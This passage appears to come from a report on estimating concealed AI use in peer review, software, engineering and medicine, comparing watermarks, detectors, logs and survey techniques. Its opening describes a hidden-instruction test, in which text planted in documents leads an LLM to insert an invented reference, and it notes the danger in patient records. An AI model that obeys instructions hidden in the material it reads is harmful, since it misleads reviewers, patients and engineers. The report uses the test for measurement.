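The method suits work that begins with a document the organisation hands out. Rao and colleagues also tried it on 52 grant proposals, and the invented reference appeared in 89% of the LLM's reviews. Planting an instruction in a patient's record or an engineering specification would be dangerous, because an LLM that staff are allowed to use could then put a false reference into a discharge letter or a hazard analysis.

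The hidden-text test is also likely to become less effective over time. Security researchers regard an LLM's tendency to follow hidden instructions as a vulnerability because attackers can exploit it, so developers have good reason to remove it. Several ICML respondents praised the test but called it "already obsolete", since both reviewers and newer models could get around it. A fall in the number of matches from one year to the next could therefore reflect changes in the models rather than a decline in AI use.

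### A pattern in everything an LLM writes

An AI provider can build a watermark into its model's output, whatever document the model is working on. When an LLM could equally well write "overcast" or "grey", it normally picks one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that new Claude models will instead make such choices using a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers won't notice a difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices in a text match those the key would produce. Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the European Union's AI Act, and about 190 organisations have signed the accompanying code of practice.

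The pattern is faint in short texts and in code, where few words are interchangeable. It also does not distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate their own drafts could end up with text marked as AI-generated. Anthropic expects light proofreading to leave too little of the watermark to detect, but a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word.

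The evidence from such a watermark grows with every word, so in a long document it can be almost conclusive. Han and Hashimoto report that Anthropic's watermark drew accusations of surveillance. They argue that strong watermarks are self-defeating, because people who fear exposure alter their text. They therefore made the watermark they proposed in November 2026 too weak to identify any single text as AI output.

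### One green or red bit per text

In their design, a secret key sorts every possible text into green or red, typically half of each. The LLM then writes a reply as follows:

1. It drafts a complete reply.
2. If the draft is green, the user receives it.
3. If the draft is red, the user receives it with probability e^(−ε). Otherwise the LLM starts again, up to a limit of 20 drafts.

Epsilon (ε) is the same privacy parameter as in randomized response. When it is 1, the LLM keeps a red draft 37% of the time and needs about 1.5 drafts per reply. About 73.1% of its replies are then green, compared with 50% of texts by people. The group estimator follows from that difference:

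estimate of AI share = (green share − 0.5) / (0.731 − 0.5)

Suppose 1,185 of 2,000 reports (59.25%) are green. The estimated AI share is then 0.0925/0.231, or 40%, with a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. The formula has the same form as Warner's, but the chance device acts only on the LLM's texts because a provider cannot control what people write themselves.

Under the privacy limit, whatever the key, the watermark can make a particular text at most e^ε times as likely, and at least 1/e^ε times as likely, as it would be from the same LLM without the watermark. When ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.7. An editor who thought there was a 40% chance that an LLM wrote a particular report among the 2,000 should raise that to 49% if the report is green and lower it to 26% if it is red, but neither result would justify an accusation.

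Han and Hashimoto tested the estimator on mixtures of 2,000 short web texts with known shares of watermarked text, from 10% to 90%.

| ε | LLM texts that are green | Average bias (points) | Range of the middle 90% of estimates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.4 | ±7.2 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.4 | ±4.0 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.1 | ±3.1 |

A harder test used 100 essays on a single question, with an epsilon of 2. The mean squared error was 0.0113, or a typical error of about 11 percentage points, although the average bias was only 0.4 points. Estimates for computer code were more biased, especially when few of the programs carried the watermark.

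For code, the estimate can be too low on average because the LLM may have only one sensible answer. If that answer is red, every new draft is red too, so fewer of the watermarked texts are green than the formula assumes. Collecting more texts doesn't remove this bias. Making more than half of all possible texts green reduces it but adds noise.

All the tests used small open models, which also generated the texts without a watermark. The colouring ignores style, so the method should work at least as well on human writing, but nobody has yet tried it on real professional documents. Editing may be the biggest obstacle. The colour depends on the exact text, so even a small correction reassigns it at random, and the document then counts as human. If LLMs drafted 40% of the reports and people corrected half of those, the estimate would be about 20%.

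### What providers would have to agree to

Estimating all AI use requires the main providers to adopt the same design. Ideally, they would also share one key. If four providers each used a separate key, a researcher would have to add up four separate estimates, which would raise the standard error for 2,000 reports from about 5 points to nearly 10. Providers that share a key also have to agree on epsilon and on the proportion of green texts, or the formula can't convert the green share into a prevalence.

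AI providers would have to leave stronger watermarks out of the same text, since a text that also carried Anthropic's current pattern would have no privacy left. That may conflict with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. Regulators would probably not accept a watermark that can't show whether a given text came from an LLM. No agreement would cover the copies of open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

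A hospital that held the key could check its clinicians one by one, and each additional text from a clinician would weaken that person's protection. A clinician who had an LLM write 100 letters would have about 73 green ones, compared with 50 for a colleague who wrote alone. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times. Han and Hashimoto acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover unlimited use by one person. An outside body should therefore hold the key, receive the texts without names, and publish only totals for large groups.

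### Measuring and punishing

Punishment changes both the behaviour a researcher is trying to measure and how well people hide it. Suppose a later conference repeats ICML's test and catches 1.5% of the reviewers under a ban instead of 4.6%. That result would be equally consistent with a fall in rule-breaking from 26% to about 8%, if the test worked as well as before, and with no fall at all, if the test now caught only one in 17 rule-breakers. Reviewers who intend to use an LLM might also choose a permissive policy next time, which would lower the rate of rule-breaking under the ban without changing anyone's use of LLMs.

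This problem may already have affected the ICML count, because the method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Bans do have some effect. Among reviewers who would accept either policy and were randomly assigned one, Pangram classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. Part of that difference may come from reviewers under the ban who used an LLM but rewrote its text more thoroughly.

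A conference that wants to track LLM use over time therefore needs to measure it without penalizing anyone. It could repeat ICML's penalty-free test of reviews under the permissive policy, or remove names before anyone looks for matches. Both options require reviewers to trust the conference's promise, and they may not trust a conference that has just rejected 497 papers. A one-bit watermark depends less on promises, because a single green text cannot serve as proof against its author, even if the policy later changes.

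## Measuring AI use among engineers and clinicians

Researchers have good tools for estimating AI use in code, weaker ones for clinical notes, and almost none for decisions. Much of what engineers and clinicians produce isn't prose. An engineer may deliver a program or a drawing, and a clinician may decide to order a scan and write down only the order. Hospitals also can't safely plant phrases in patient records to detect AI use, as conferences can in the papers they send to reviewers.

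### AI-written code on GitHub

Programmers save changes to a shared project in batches called commits, each with an author and a date. GitHub, the largest host of such projects, therefore holds code from before and after LLMs became good at programming. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) used this archive to estimate how much new code in Python, a widely used programming language, came from AI.

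They classified functions (self-contained blocks of code that each do one job) and kept only those in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines. Their human examples were 4,000 functions from GitHub projects from 2018 and from published sets of programming problems. To get matching AI examples, they had one LLM describe each human function in English and another write a new function from that description alone, so the new code did the same job without copying the original's style.

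The classifier that Daniotti and colleagues trained on these pairs reached an AUC of 0.964 on functions it had not seen. This means that a randomly chosen AI function scores higher than a randomly chosen human one 96.4% of the time, not that 96.4% of verdicts are right. To account for wrong verdicts, they corrected the flagged share with the formula that also applies to document detectors. As a hypothetical example, a classifier with this AUC might catch 90% of AI functions and wrongly flag 10% of human ones. A flagged share of 34% would then give a corrected share of (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 30%.

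*Science* published a revised version of the 2025 preprint in 2026. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* gives the revised figures, which differ little from the preprint's.

| Country | AI-written share of Python functions, end of 2024 (preprint) | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 30.1% | 29% |
| Germany | 24.3% | 23% |
| France | 23.2% | 24% |
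| India | 21.6% | 20% |
| Russia | 15.4% | 15% |
| China | 11.7% | 12% |

The evidence for growth is strong. The corrected American share was about zero in 2020 and jumped soon after the releases of GitHub Copilot (a coding assistant), ChatGPT and GPT-4. Gradual changes in programmers' habits would not cause jumps at those times.

The level is less certain. Many of the human examples date from 2018, and programmers may since have picked up habits from the AI code they read. If that raised the false positive rate in the example from 10% to 15%, the estimate would fall from 30% to 25%. The AI examples are also whole functions that an LLM wrote in one go. AI code is harder to recognise when developers accept suggestions line by line or edit them heavily. If that lowered recall from 90% to 75%, the estimate would rise from 30% to 37%.

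Comparisons between countries depend on the classifier having equal recall everywhere, which is doubtful. All the AI examples came from OpenAI's models, which users in China and Russia had trouble accessing. If users there were more likely to use other models, the classifier may have missed more of their AI-written code. Many Chinese programmers also use a different site, Gitee.

The classifier is too imprecise to judge individuals. Daniotti and colleagues estimated each developer's AI share from eight functions at a time to study how output changed with AI use. With the invented error rates, each estimate has a standard error of about 21 percentage points, which is tolerable only when averaging over many developers.

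These figures are shares of open-source Python functions, so they don't give the share of developers who use AI or show whether anyone was entitled to know about that use. They also stop at the end of 2024, and AI's share of new code has almost certainly grown a great deal since then.

### Signed commits and company logs

Some coding agents, which are LLM systems that edit and run programs themselves, label the commits they help write. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, by default adds a line naming Claude as a co-author. Counting these labels is easy and produces very few false positives, since hardly anyone would add one by hand. The count misses autocomplete, code pasted from a chatbot, and agents whose users have turned the label off. It can also rise just because developers switch from a tool that doesn't label commits to one that does. Each label applies to a whole commit, so it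 doesn't show how much of the code the agent wrote.

Employers can also look at the logs of the tools they pay for, which show who used each tool and how many suggestions they accepted. These logs cover autocomplete and agents, but not a function that an engineer pastes in from a personal ChatGPT account. They can also overcount AI use, because an engineer may accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later.

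Suppose that engineers at an invented company write 1,000 functions in a month.

| How an LLM contributed | Functions | Commit labels | Company logs | Classifier estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's agent wrote and signed it | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Company's autocomplete wrote it | 100 | – | 100 | 100 |
| Engineer pasted it from a personal account | 80 | – | – | 80 |
| Chatbot explained the method, engineer wrote the code | 50 | – | – | – |
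| No LLM | 650 | – | – | – |
| Total | 1,000 | 120 | 220 | 300 |

The difference between the classifier's 30% and the logs' 22% is the code from personal accounts, if the correction for the classifier's errors is exact. If the company assumed a false positive rate of 15% when the true rate was 10%, it would estimate 25% instead of 30%, find a gap of only 3 points, and miss more than half of the pasted code. None of the three methods would detect the 50 functions whose design came from a chatbot.

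### Drawings, calculations and certified software

Python code on GitHub is a poor guide to the code in a flight computer or a reactor's protection system, which is usually private and often in another language. Aviation companies keep records of their software tools, but these may contain little about LLMs. DO-178C, the main standard for software in airliners, requires a company to qualify a tool (show that it is dependable) if the tool replaces a required step and nobody verifies its output. A programmer who has an LLM draft some code and then sends it through the normal reviews and tests doesn't have to qualify the LLM, so it would not appear in the qualification records, even if the reviewers had barely looked at the code.

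AI use is even harder to detect in drawings than in text, because a drawing contains few words to count and a drainage pipe has the same coordinates whether a person or a program placed it. In the ethics case about the engineer who used AI for a report and site plans, a text detector might have flagged the report, which the engineer had checked closely, but not the plans, which lacked required safety features.

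A file's version history could help detect AI use. If a complete layout appears between one save and the next, the engineer probably didn't draw it by hand in that time. But it may have come from an earlier project, a supplier's catalogue or an ordinary script, so someone would have to ask the engineer. A firm that keeps the inputs and outputs of its AI tools, as North Carolina's licensing board requires, could check whether one of those tools produced the layout.

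Text methods are better suited to hazard analyses, test procedures and inspection reports. A firm could compare the vocabulary of its recent documents with that of documents written before ChatGPT. It would first need to remove standard clauses, because engineers copy these from project to project, so one clause written by an LLM could appear in 50 documents.

### What British GPs report

For clinicians, the best evidence of change over time comes from three surveys of general practitioners (GPs) in the United Kingdom. *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care* (Blease, Locher and colleagues, 2024) reports the first. *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) reports a repeat of the survey a year later, and *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*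 (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports a third round with the same core questions.

| Survey date | Respondents | Had used generative AI in clinical practice |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 1,006 | 20% |
| January 2025 | 1,005 | 25% |
| January 2026 | 1,004 | 52% |

Sampling error on the latest figure is about 3 points either way, but the respondents were not a random sample. All were members of Doctors.net.uk, a professional network, and each received a £7.50 voucher. In 2026, 9,392 GPs logged in while the invitation was on the site, and the number who opened the survey was about 12% of that. The survey closed once it had about 1,000 complete responses, so it has no conventional response rate.

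The sample contained too few older GPs, who use AI less, but reweighting it to match the age groups on the national medical register lowers the 52% only to about 51%. If respondents were unusually interested in technology, that would be harder to correct for, because no register records such interest. The 52% may also be too low, since Blease and colleagues acknowledge that some GPs may have been reluctant to disclose their use.

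The rise of 27 points in a year (the paper reports 24) may be partly due to the survey's list of tools. In 2025, 44 GPs named Heidi Health, an AI scribe that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, under "other". In the 2026 results it has its own category, with 242 users, or 24% of the sample. Some GPs may not have thought of a scribe as generative AI until they saw one listed. But the share using ChatGPT, which was listed both times, also rose from 18% to 35%, so much of the increase is probably real.

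Most of these GPs were not defying a ban. In 2025, only 3% said their employer had prohibited generative AI, while 85% said their employer had not encouraged it. But the 35 GPs who reported a ban were more likely than others to use AI. People who use AI may be more likely to know the rules about it, or employers may issue bans after noticing that staff use it. With only 35 people, the result could also be due to chance.

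In a separate 2025 poll of 2,108 GPs, the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) distinguished between AI tools that GPs got from their practice and tools they found themselves. According to DJS Research's *Just over a quarter of GPs now use AI in the workplace* (2025), 13% used only tools from their practice, 11% only tools they had found themselves, and 4% both. Optum UK, a healthcare company, partly funded the focus groups that accompanied the poll.

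The line between approved and unapproved AI scribes is blurry. In June 2025, NHS England told GPs to stop using scribes that did not meet its standards. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, surveyed 598 GPs and found that 40% currently used a scribe. The GPs named 34 products. Among current users, 63% had chosen theirs on a colleague's recommendation, and only 26% said that their practice had commissioned it. Of the users who described what they did with a scribe, 9% mentioned help with clinical decisions, which goes beyond a scribe's intended purpose. A practice that counted scribe use as note-taking would miss these uses.

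Estimates of scribe use also depend heavily on who answers the survey. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* reports that only 14% of 1,003 GPs on Doctors.net.uk used a scribe in August 2025. Derksen and colleagues' respondents were younger and more often male than GPs in general, but weighting raised their estimate to 43%, so those imbalances can't explain why it is higher. Timing may explain some of the gap, because scribes were spreading quickly and the surveys were run at different times, but the GPs who answered a survey about scribes may also have been unusually keen on them.

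### Unapproved tools in American hospitals

The American figures come largely from companies with an interest in the subject. Wolters Kluwer, which sells reference products to hospitals, surveyed 518 healthcare providers and administrators in December 2025 (Paone, 2026, *Survey finds use of unauthorized ‘shadow AI’ tools running rampant*). Wolters Kluwer (2026) announced that 40% had encountered an unauthorised AI tool at work and nearly 20% had used one. BenefitsPRO's *Unsanctioned AI tool usage surges in health care amid staff burnout* (2026) specifies that the 40% had encountered such a tool without using it, and that a further 17% had used one. EMARKETER reports that about one in ten said they had used one for direct patient care.

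The survey's infographic, *How are shadow AI tools used in healthcare?*, also advertises Wolters Kluwer's clinical AI product. A hospital worried about unapproved tools is a likely customer for an approved one. This commercial interest is a reason to look closely at the sample and the wording, though it doesn't show that the figures are wrong.

A survey by Black Book Market Research found a much higher figure in the same month. *Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’ in healthcare*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 58% of 136 front-line staff had used a generic AI tool, such as ChatGPT or Copilot, for work in the previous month. Even if those staff were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from 50% to 66%.

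The two surveys asked different questions, which probably explains much of the difference between 17% and 58%. To report using an "unauthorised" tool, respondents have to know the rule and admit to breaking it. A generic tool may be one the hospital allows. The lower figure therefore probably understates unapproved use, while the higher one includes some approved use. Neither survey used a protected question, such as a list experiment.

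### AI text in patient records

No study appears to have estimated how much of the text in real clinical notes, patient messages or radiology reports is AI-generated. Automated detection looks feasible under laboratory conditions. In *The detectability paradox*, clinical experts correctly distinguished LLM-written medical reports from human-written ones only 60% of the time, while an automated classifier was right 98% of the time. Real notes would be harder to classify because clinicians edit AI drafts and combine them with their own text and material from earlier notes.

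A classifier also has to match the task the LLM was used for. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) reports that LLMs made existing notes shorter, with longer sentences and more general terms. In *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles*, LLMs wrote notes with more sentences and more repetition than physicians did. A researcher who treated length as a sign of AI use would get opposite results in the two settings.

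Copied text is a bigger problem in medical records than in journal articles. Henry's *Half of words in clinical notes copied, pasted from prior visits* describes an analysis of more than 104 million American notes in which 50.1% of the text duplicated earlier notes about the same patient. The share rose from 33% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020, according to Healthcare IT News' *AI study finds 50% of patient notes duplicated*, so heavy copying predates ChatGPT. If an LLM writes a paragraph when a patient is admitted and staff copy it into the next nine daily notes, a detector may flag ten notes for one use of AI. Templates cause a similar error. If a hospital adds the word "comprehensive" to its standard discharge letter, a word-frequency estimator could falsely show a surge in LLM use.

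Researchers can remove passages that appear in the patient's earlier notes or recur across many patients, and analyse only what remains. They should still count copied AI text separately, because it may do harm. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested how LLMs summarised hospital stays from records that already contained LLM-written summaries. The new summaries were slightly but consistently worse than when the records contained the same amount of copied or template text.

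Clinicians use approved AI scribes openly. HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026) reports that 21% of 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions had adopted one. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Franklin, Horst and colleagues, 2025) found that scribes had contributed to 20.1% of visit notes at one health system less than three months after it introduced them.

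Subtracting the scribes' share from a detector's estimate can be misleading. Suppose a detector flags 220 of 1,000 notes, 200 of which came from an approved scribe. With 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the corrected estimate is that 27% of the notes contain AI text, suggesting that 7% contain AI text from other sources. But a detector may be better at recognising scribe notes than notes in which a clinician had a chatbot reword a paragraph. If it caught 95% of the scribe notes, they would account for 190 of the flags. The other 30 flags, among the remaining 800 notes, would imply AI text in about 28 notes, or 3% of the total, using the same recall and false positive rate as before. Researchers should therefore use the scribe's log to remove its notes before analysing the rest.

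When a hospital's record system uses AI to draft replies to patients' messages, the hospital can measure AI use more directly by comparing each draft with what the clinician sent. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In real-world pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always edited them first. The amount of editing partly indicates how much clinicians rely on the AI, although a clinician who sends a draft unchanged may have read it carefully and found nothing to correct.

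### Advice that leaves no text

A GP can describe a patient's symptoms to ChatGPT, read its list of possible illnesses, order a blood test it suggested, and write the note unaided. The AI may have changed the patient's care, but even a perfect detector of AI-written text would find nothing in the note. In the 2026 survey, 14% of all GPs said they had used generative AI for differential diagnosis (working out which illnesses could explain a patient's symptoms). Among GPs who used AI, 47% of locums, who fill in at different practices, reported using it this way, compared with 21% of partners. A practice's logs may miss much of this use if locums bring their own phones and accounts.

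A company that runs a chatbot can record clinicians' queries even when patients' notes don't mention AI. *Adoption, usability and perceived clinical value* (2025) reports that iatroX, a British AI reference service for clinicians, had more than 19,000 users and received 40,000 clinical queries in its first 16 weeks. A hospital can collect similar data by running its own assistant. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) gave 28 physicians an assistant for a month. The physicians held 482 conversations with it, and 64% of the physicians used it daily. Such logs can show that a clinician sought advice, but not whether they followed it or what they asked another chatbot at home.

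Network logs cover more, because they list the websites that each device on the hospital's network connects to. They could show visits to ChatGPT without relying on anyone's answers. They miss phones that use a mobile network and include connections software makes automatically, such as those from an assistant built into a browser. On a ward where ten people share a computer, the log may not show who was using it. To find out whether a visit concerned a patient, the hospital would have to decrypt and read the traffic, which could expose patients' details and employees' private messages. Daily totals for each department, without names, would be enough to show a trend and intrude much less.

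Hospital pharmacists compare the controlled drugs that leave the cabinet with the doses on patients' charts, and investigate any that don't match. A hospital could check AI use in the same way, by comparing sessions with its approved LLM against the AI use that clinicians noted in patients' records. At the hypothetical hospital described earlier, where 34 of 100 clinicians didn't report their AI use, this would find the 18 who had used the approved tool but miss the 16 who had used a banned one. Auditors would have to open patients' records, so a small random sample is better than a check of every session.

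A researcher who accompanies a doctor for a shift can notice things that no log contains, such as the doctor consulting a phone, and ask afterwards what it was for. Doctors may behave differently while someone is watching, particularly if the hospital bans AI, and patients have to accept a stranger in the room. Observation also measures the share of shifts in which doctors use AI rather than the share of doctors who use it, so it will give a lower figure than a survey if most users turn to an LLM only now and then. Observers should not record names, because doing so would give doctors good reason to refuse.

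### When a 20-point gap means hidden use

Suppose a hospital group with 10,000 staff finds in its logs that 30% used an approved AI tool last month. It also runs a crosswise survey of 1,000 staff and estimates that 50% used any AI tool. The difference seems to imply that 20% use AI secretly.

The survey's standard error is about 3.2 points, so sampling error alone gives the gap a 95% confidence interval of 14 to 26 points. Random answers to a crosswise question would also produce an estimate of 50%, so the survey needs an anchor question.

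The two figures also have to measure the same thing.

| What must hold | How it could fail | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The same staff are in both figures | The 10,000 accounts include people on long leave | Too large |
| The period is the same | The logs cover one month, but respondents think back over a year | Too large |
| The logs cover every approved tool | One department bought its own scribe | Too large |
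| Use means the same in both | Respondents count AI summaries in search results | Too large |
| Use means the same in both | The logs count people who opened the tool and closed it again | Too small |
| Respondents answer truthfully | Some users hide their use even from the crosswise question | Too small |

Modest errors can remove most of the gap. Suppose 1,000 of the accounts belong to people on leave, none of whom used the tools. The 3,000 logged users are then 33% of the 9,000 working staff. If another 450 people used only the department's scribe, approved use rises to 38%. If 4 points of the survey estimate came from people who counted search summaries as AI use, overall use falls to 46%. The gap is then about 8 points, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 14.

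Even an accurate gap would understate the share of staff who use unapproved tools, because it leaves out people who use both approved and unapproved ones. In the RCGP poll, 28% of GPs used any AI and 17% used tools from their practice. Subtracting one from the other leaves 11%, but 15% used tools they had obtained themselves, so 4% used both. If the same proportion of approved users at the hospital group also used unapproved tools, they would be 7% of staff, already counted in the logged 30%. Unapproved use would then total 27%, not 20%.

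Unapproved use is also not always hidden. Some of the 20% may have told their manager or mentioned the AI in the patient's record, and others may work in departments with no rule about it. Some of the 30% may have used an approved tool without making the note the hospital requires. The gap equals hidden use only if everyone in it had a duty to report their use and did not, and everyone in the logs reported theirs.

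The hospital group would do better to ask about hidden use directly, with a crosswise statement such as "In the past 30 days, I used an AI tool for work that my hospital has not approved, and I did not report it." To test the survey method, it could have an outside body put the question about any AI use to 400 people whose logs show that they used an approved tool that month. The estimate for this group should be close to 100%. If it were 80%, the survey would be missing one user in five, and the 50% estimate for all staff should be nearer 63%. It might need to be higher still, because people who use unapproved tools have more reason to hide it than the 400 do.

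## Choosing a method and combining estimates

Few hospitals, laboratories or journals can afford to try every method, and the cheapest one that answers the question is often good enough. The fourth column of the table gives the number of people or texts needed for a 95% confidence interval of ±5 percentage points, assuming that the rate of AI use is 60% and the method works as intended.

| Method | What it counts | Likely bias | Number needed | Cost | Privacy | What it can't see |
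|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | People | Low under a ban, high where employers reward use | 370 | Low | Rests on trust | Hidden or forgotten use |
| Question about colleagues | Impressions | Either way | A few hundred | Low | Good | Private use |
| Randomized response (two coins) | People | Low if people refuse to say "yes" | 1,500 | Medium | Answer is weak evidence | Forgotten use, determined liars |
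| Crosswise model with anchor | People | Towards 50% before correction | 1,900 | Medium | Answer is weak evidence | Forgotten use, determined liars |
| List experiment | People | Low if users leave AI out, towards 50% if people count carelessly | 6,100 | Medium | Good except for extreme counts | Forgotten use, determined liars |
| Word frequencies | Texts or sentences | Either way | Thousands of texts | Low | Good without names | Help that leaves no trace in the wording |
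| Document detector | Documents | Low if writers disguise AI text | 600, plus texts of known origin | Medium | Poor if names are attached | Help that leaves no trace in the wording |
| Hidden instructions | Documents | Very low | No number is enough | Low | Exposes individuals | Anyone who rewrites the output |
| One-bit watermark | Texts | Low after any editing | 6,600 | Needs providers to agree | Good for a single text | Models without the mark |
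| Tool logs | Accounts | Low for AI use overall | All staff | Low | Poor unless reduced to totals | Personal accounts and phones |

The crosswise figure assumes that one person in ten answers at random. The detector figure assumes a known recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. The watermark figure assumes an epsilon of 1.

### One workforce, three survey methods

Suppose 60% of 2,000 surveyed professionals used AI last month. If 40% of the users deny it, a direct question gives an estimate of 36% on average. The standard error is only 1.1 points, so the estimate looks precise even though it is 24 points too low.

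Comparing a biased method with a noisy one requires a measure that covers both faults. Any estimate misses the truth by the sum of two parts:

estimate − truth = (estimate − average estimate) + (average estimate − truth)

The first part is chance and the second is bias. Squaring the sum gives the square of each part plus twice their product. Over many repeats of the survey the product averages to zero, because chance errors cancel out while the bias stays the same. That leaves

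mean squared error = variance + bias²

The square root of this, in percentage points, is the "total error" in the next table.

| Method | What goes wrong | Average estimate | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 40% of users deny it | 36% | 1.1 | 24.0 |
| Direct question | 5% of users deny it | 57% | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Randomized response, p = 0.75 | Nothing | 60% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
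| Randomized response, p = 0.75 | 10% of people always say "no" | 49% | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| List experiment | Nothing | 60% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| List experiment | 20% of users leave AI out of the count | 48% | 4.5 | 12.8 |

When 40% of users would lie to a direct question, list experiments and randomized response are both far better than asking directly, even if some people don't answer as instructed. When only 5% would lie, the direct question is better than a list experiment, even if every count is truthful, and better than randomized response if one person in ten always says "no". Randomized response would do slightly better than the direct question if nearly everyone followed the instructions, but its advantage disappears once just over 2% of people always say "no". Validation studies have found much more non-compliance than that, so the direct question is the safer choice in this case.

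If v is the variance that a method would have with a single respondent, its variance with n respondents is v/n, and a protected question has the smaller total error when

n > (v of protected question − v of direct question) / (bias² of direct question − bias² of protected question)

Here v is about 0.24 for the direct question, 0.99 for the coins and 4 for the list. If nobody lies on the list and 40% of users lie to the direct question, the list is better than the direct question with more than about 65 people. If only 5% lie to the direct question, the list needs more than about 4,200 people to be better. If people lie as much on the list as they do to the direct question, the list is not better at any sample size.

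A direct question underestimates AI use by the true rate multiplied by the share of users who deny it. If 40% of users deny it, the estimate is 24 percentage points too low when 60% of people use AI, but only 4 points too low when 10% do. A direct question is therefore often adequate for measuring a rare practice, unless the study needs to know the ratio of the true rate to the reported rate.

### Thirty years of list experiments

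Researchers have to guess how biased the answers to a direct question will be before they run the survey, and the best guide is how large that bias has been on other subjects. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) collects 264 list experiments that each have a matching direct question, on subjects from vote buying to drug use. It sorts them by whether researchers expected people to hide something or to exaggerate it.

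| Subject | Expected error | Direct minus list (points) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote buying | Hiding | −8.4 | 19 |
| Criticism of authoritarian regimes | Hiding | −8 | 13 |
| Religious prejudice | Hiding | −1 | 12 |
| Racial prejudice | Hiding | +4 | 9 |
| Voting in elections | Exaggeration | +7 | 10 |
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Exaggeration | +14.2 | 21 |
| All subjects | Hiding | −3.5 | 196 |
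| All subjects | Exaggeration | +12 | 68 |

An average bias of 3.5 points is too small to justify most list experiments. With 2,000 respondents, half of whom have the trait, the list has a standard error of 4.1 points and the direct question 1.1. The list's variance is about 14 times as large, so it would need about 28,000 people to be as precise as the direct question is with 2,000. For the list to be more accurate, the direct question has to be off by at least 5.6 points with 1,000 people, or 3.9 points with 2,000. At a bias of 3.5 points, the list would need about 2,500 people to be as accurate as the direct question. The 5.6- and 3.9-point thresholds and some of the averages come from *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, which replaces slightly different figures in the article.

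A study needs even more respondents to show that a bias exists than to reduce it. With 1,000 respondents, it has an 80% chance of detecting the bias only if the bias exceeds 16 percentage points. Blair and colleagues judged that 98 of the 264 experiments were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate. Only 59 were large enough to be more accurate than a direct question and to detect bias reliably.

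Results also vary widely around these averages. On a new subject that people might hide, the direct question's estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 points below the list's to 19 points above it. The comparison measures bias only if the list's estimate is correct, and almost none of these studies could check that.

### A test against a known vote

Survey estimates can be checked against election results. In 2011 Mississippi voted on an amendment to its constitution declaring that life begins at conception. A telephone poll the day before found 44% opposed, but 57.6% voted against it. For *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro then telephoned 2,655 people who, according to state records, had voted in 19 counties where opposition had been unexpectedly strong. The official "no" vote in those counties was 65.3%.

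The researchers compared four methods. One was an endorsement experiment, in which respondents rated the state's governor after a random half had been told that he campaigned for the amendment. Lower ratings from that half are a sign of opposition to the amendment.

| Method | Average error in the "no" vote (points) | Refused or didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | −23.6 | 19.4% |
| List experiment | −14.9 | 2% |
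| Endorsement experiment | +6.9 | 0.3% |
| Randomized response | +4.0 | 13.3% |

The direct question's error was almost the same size as in the example where 40% of AI users lie. The list experiment removed only slightly more than a third of that error, and it failed the test for design effects.

For randomized response, people tossed a coin and said "yes" if it came up heads or if they had voted for the amendment. Only those who got tails and had not voted for it should have said "no", so doubling their share estimates the opposition. Of those who answered, 31.6% said "no", which implies that 63% had voted against the amendment. However, some people may not have tossed the coin. When asked about an earlier practice toss, 65% of those who answered reported heads, when about 50% would be expected. Under one set of assumptions about people who never tossed the coin, the estimate falls to 54.9%,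 which is still much closer to the truth than the direct question's estimate.

### From votes to AI use

The success of randomized response in Mississippi may not carry over to a ban on AI, because the coin flip there only required people to say they had voted for the amendment, which was the respectable answer. In the usual AI question, the coin flip requires some non-users to say they broke a rule, and this is the instruction people refuse to follow. A survey could copy Mississippi by using the statement "I wrote all my reviews without an LLM" and telling people to say "yes" if the coin comes up heads. But then only users should ever say "no", so that answer is effectively an admission of LLM use. Opponents of the amendment in Mississippi were willing to give the equally revealing answer, but they did not risk having a paper rejected.

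The 23.6-point error is also closer to a worst case than a typical one. Rosenfeld and colleagues chose an issue on which the polls had failed, and counties where they expected the most concealment. They also used a live interviewer, whereas most surveys of AI use are online forms. But people know how they voted, while many are unsure whether they "used AI", and neither randomized response nor list experiments can correct for that uncertainty.

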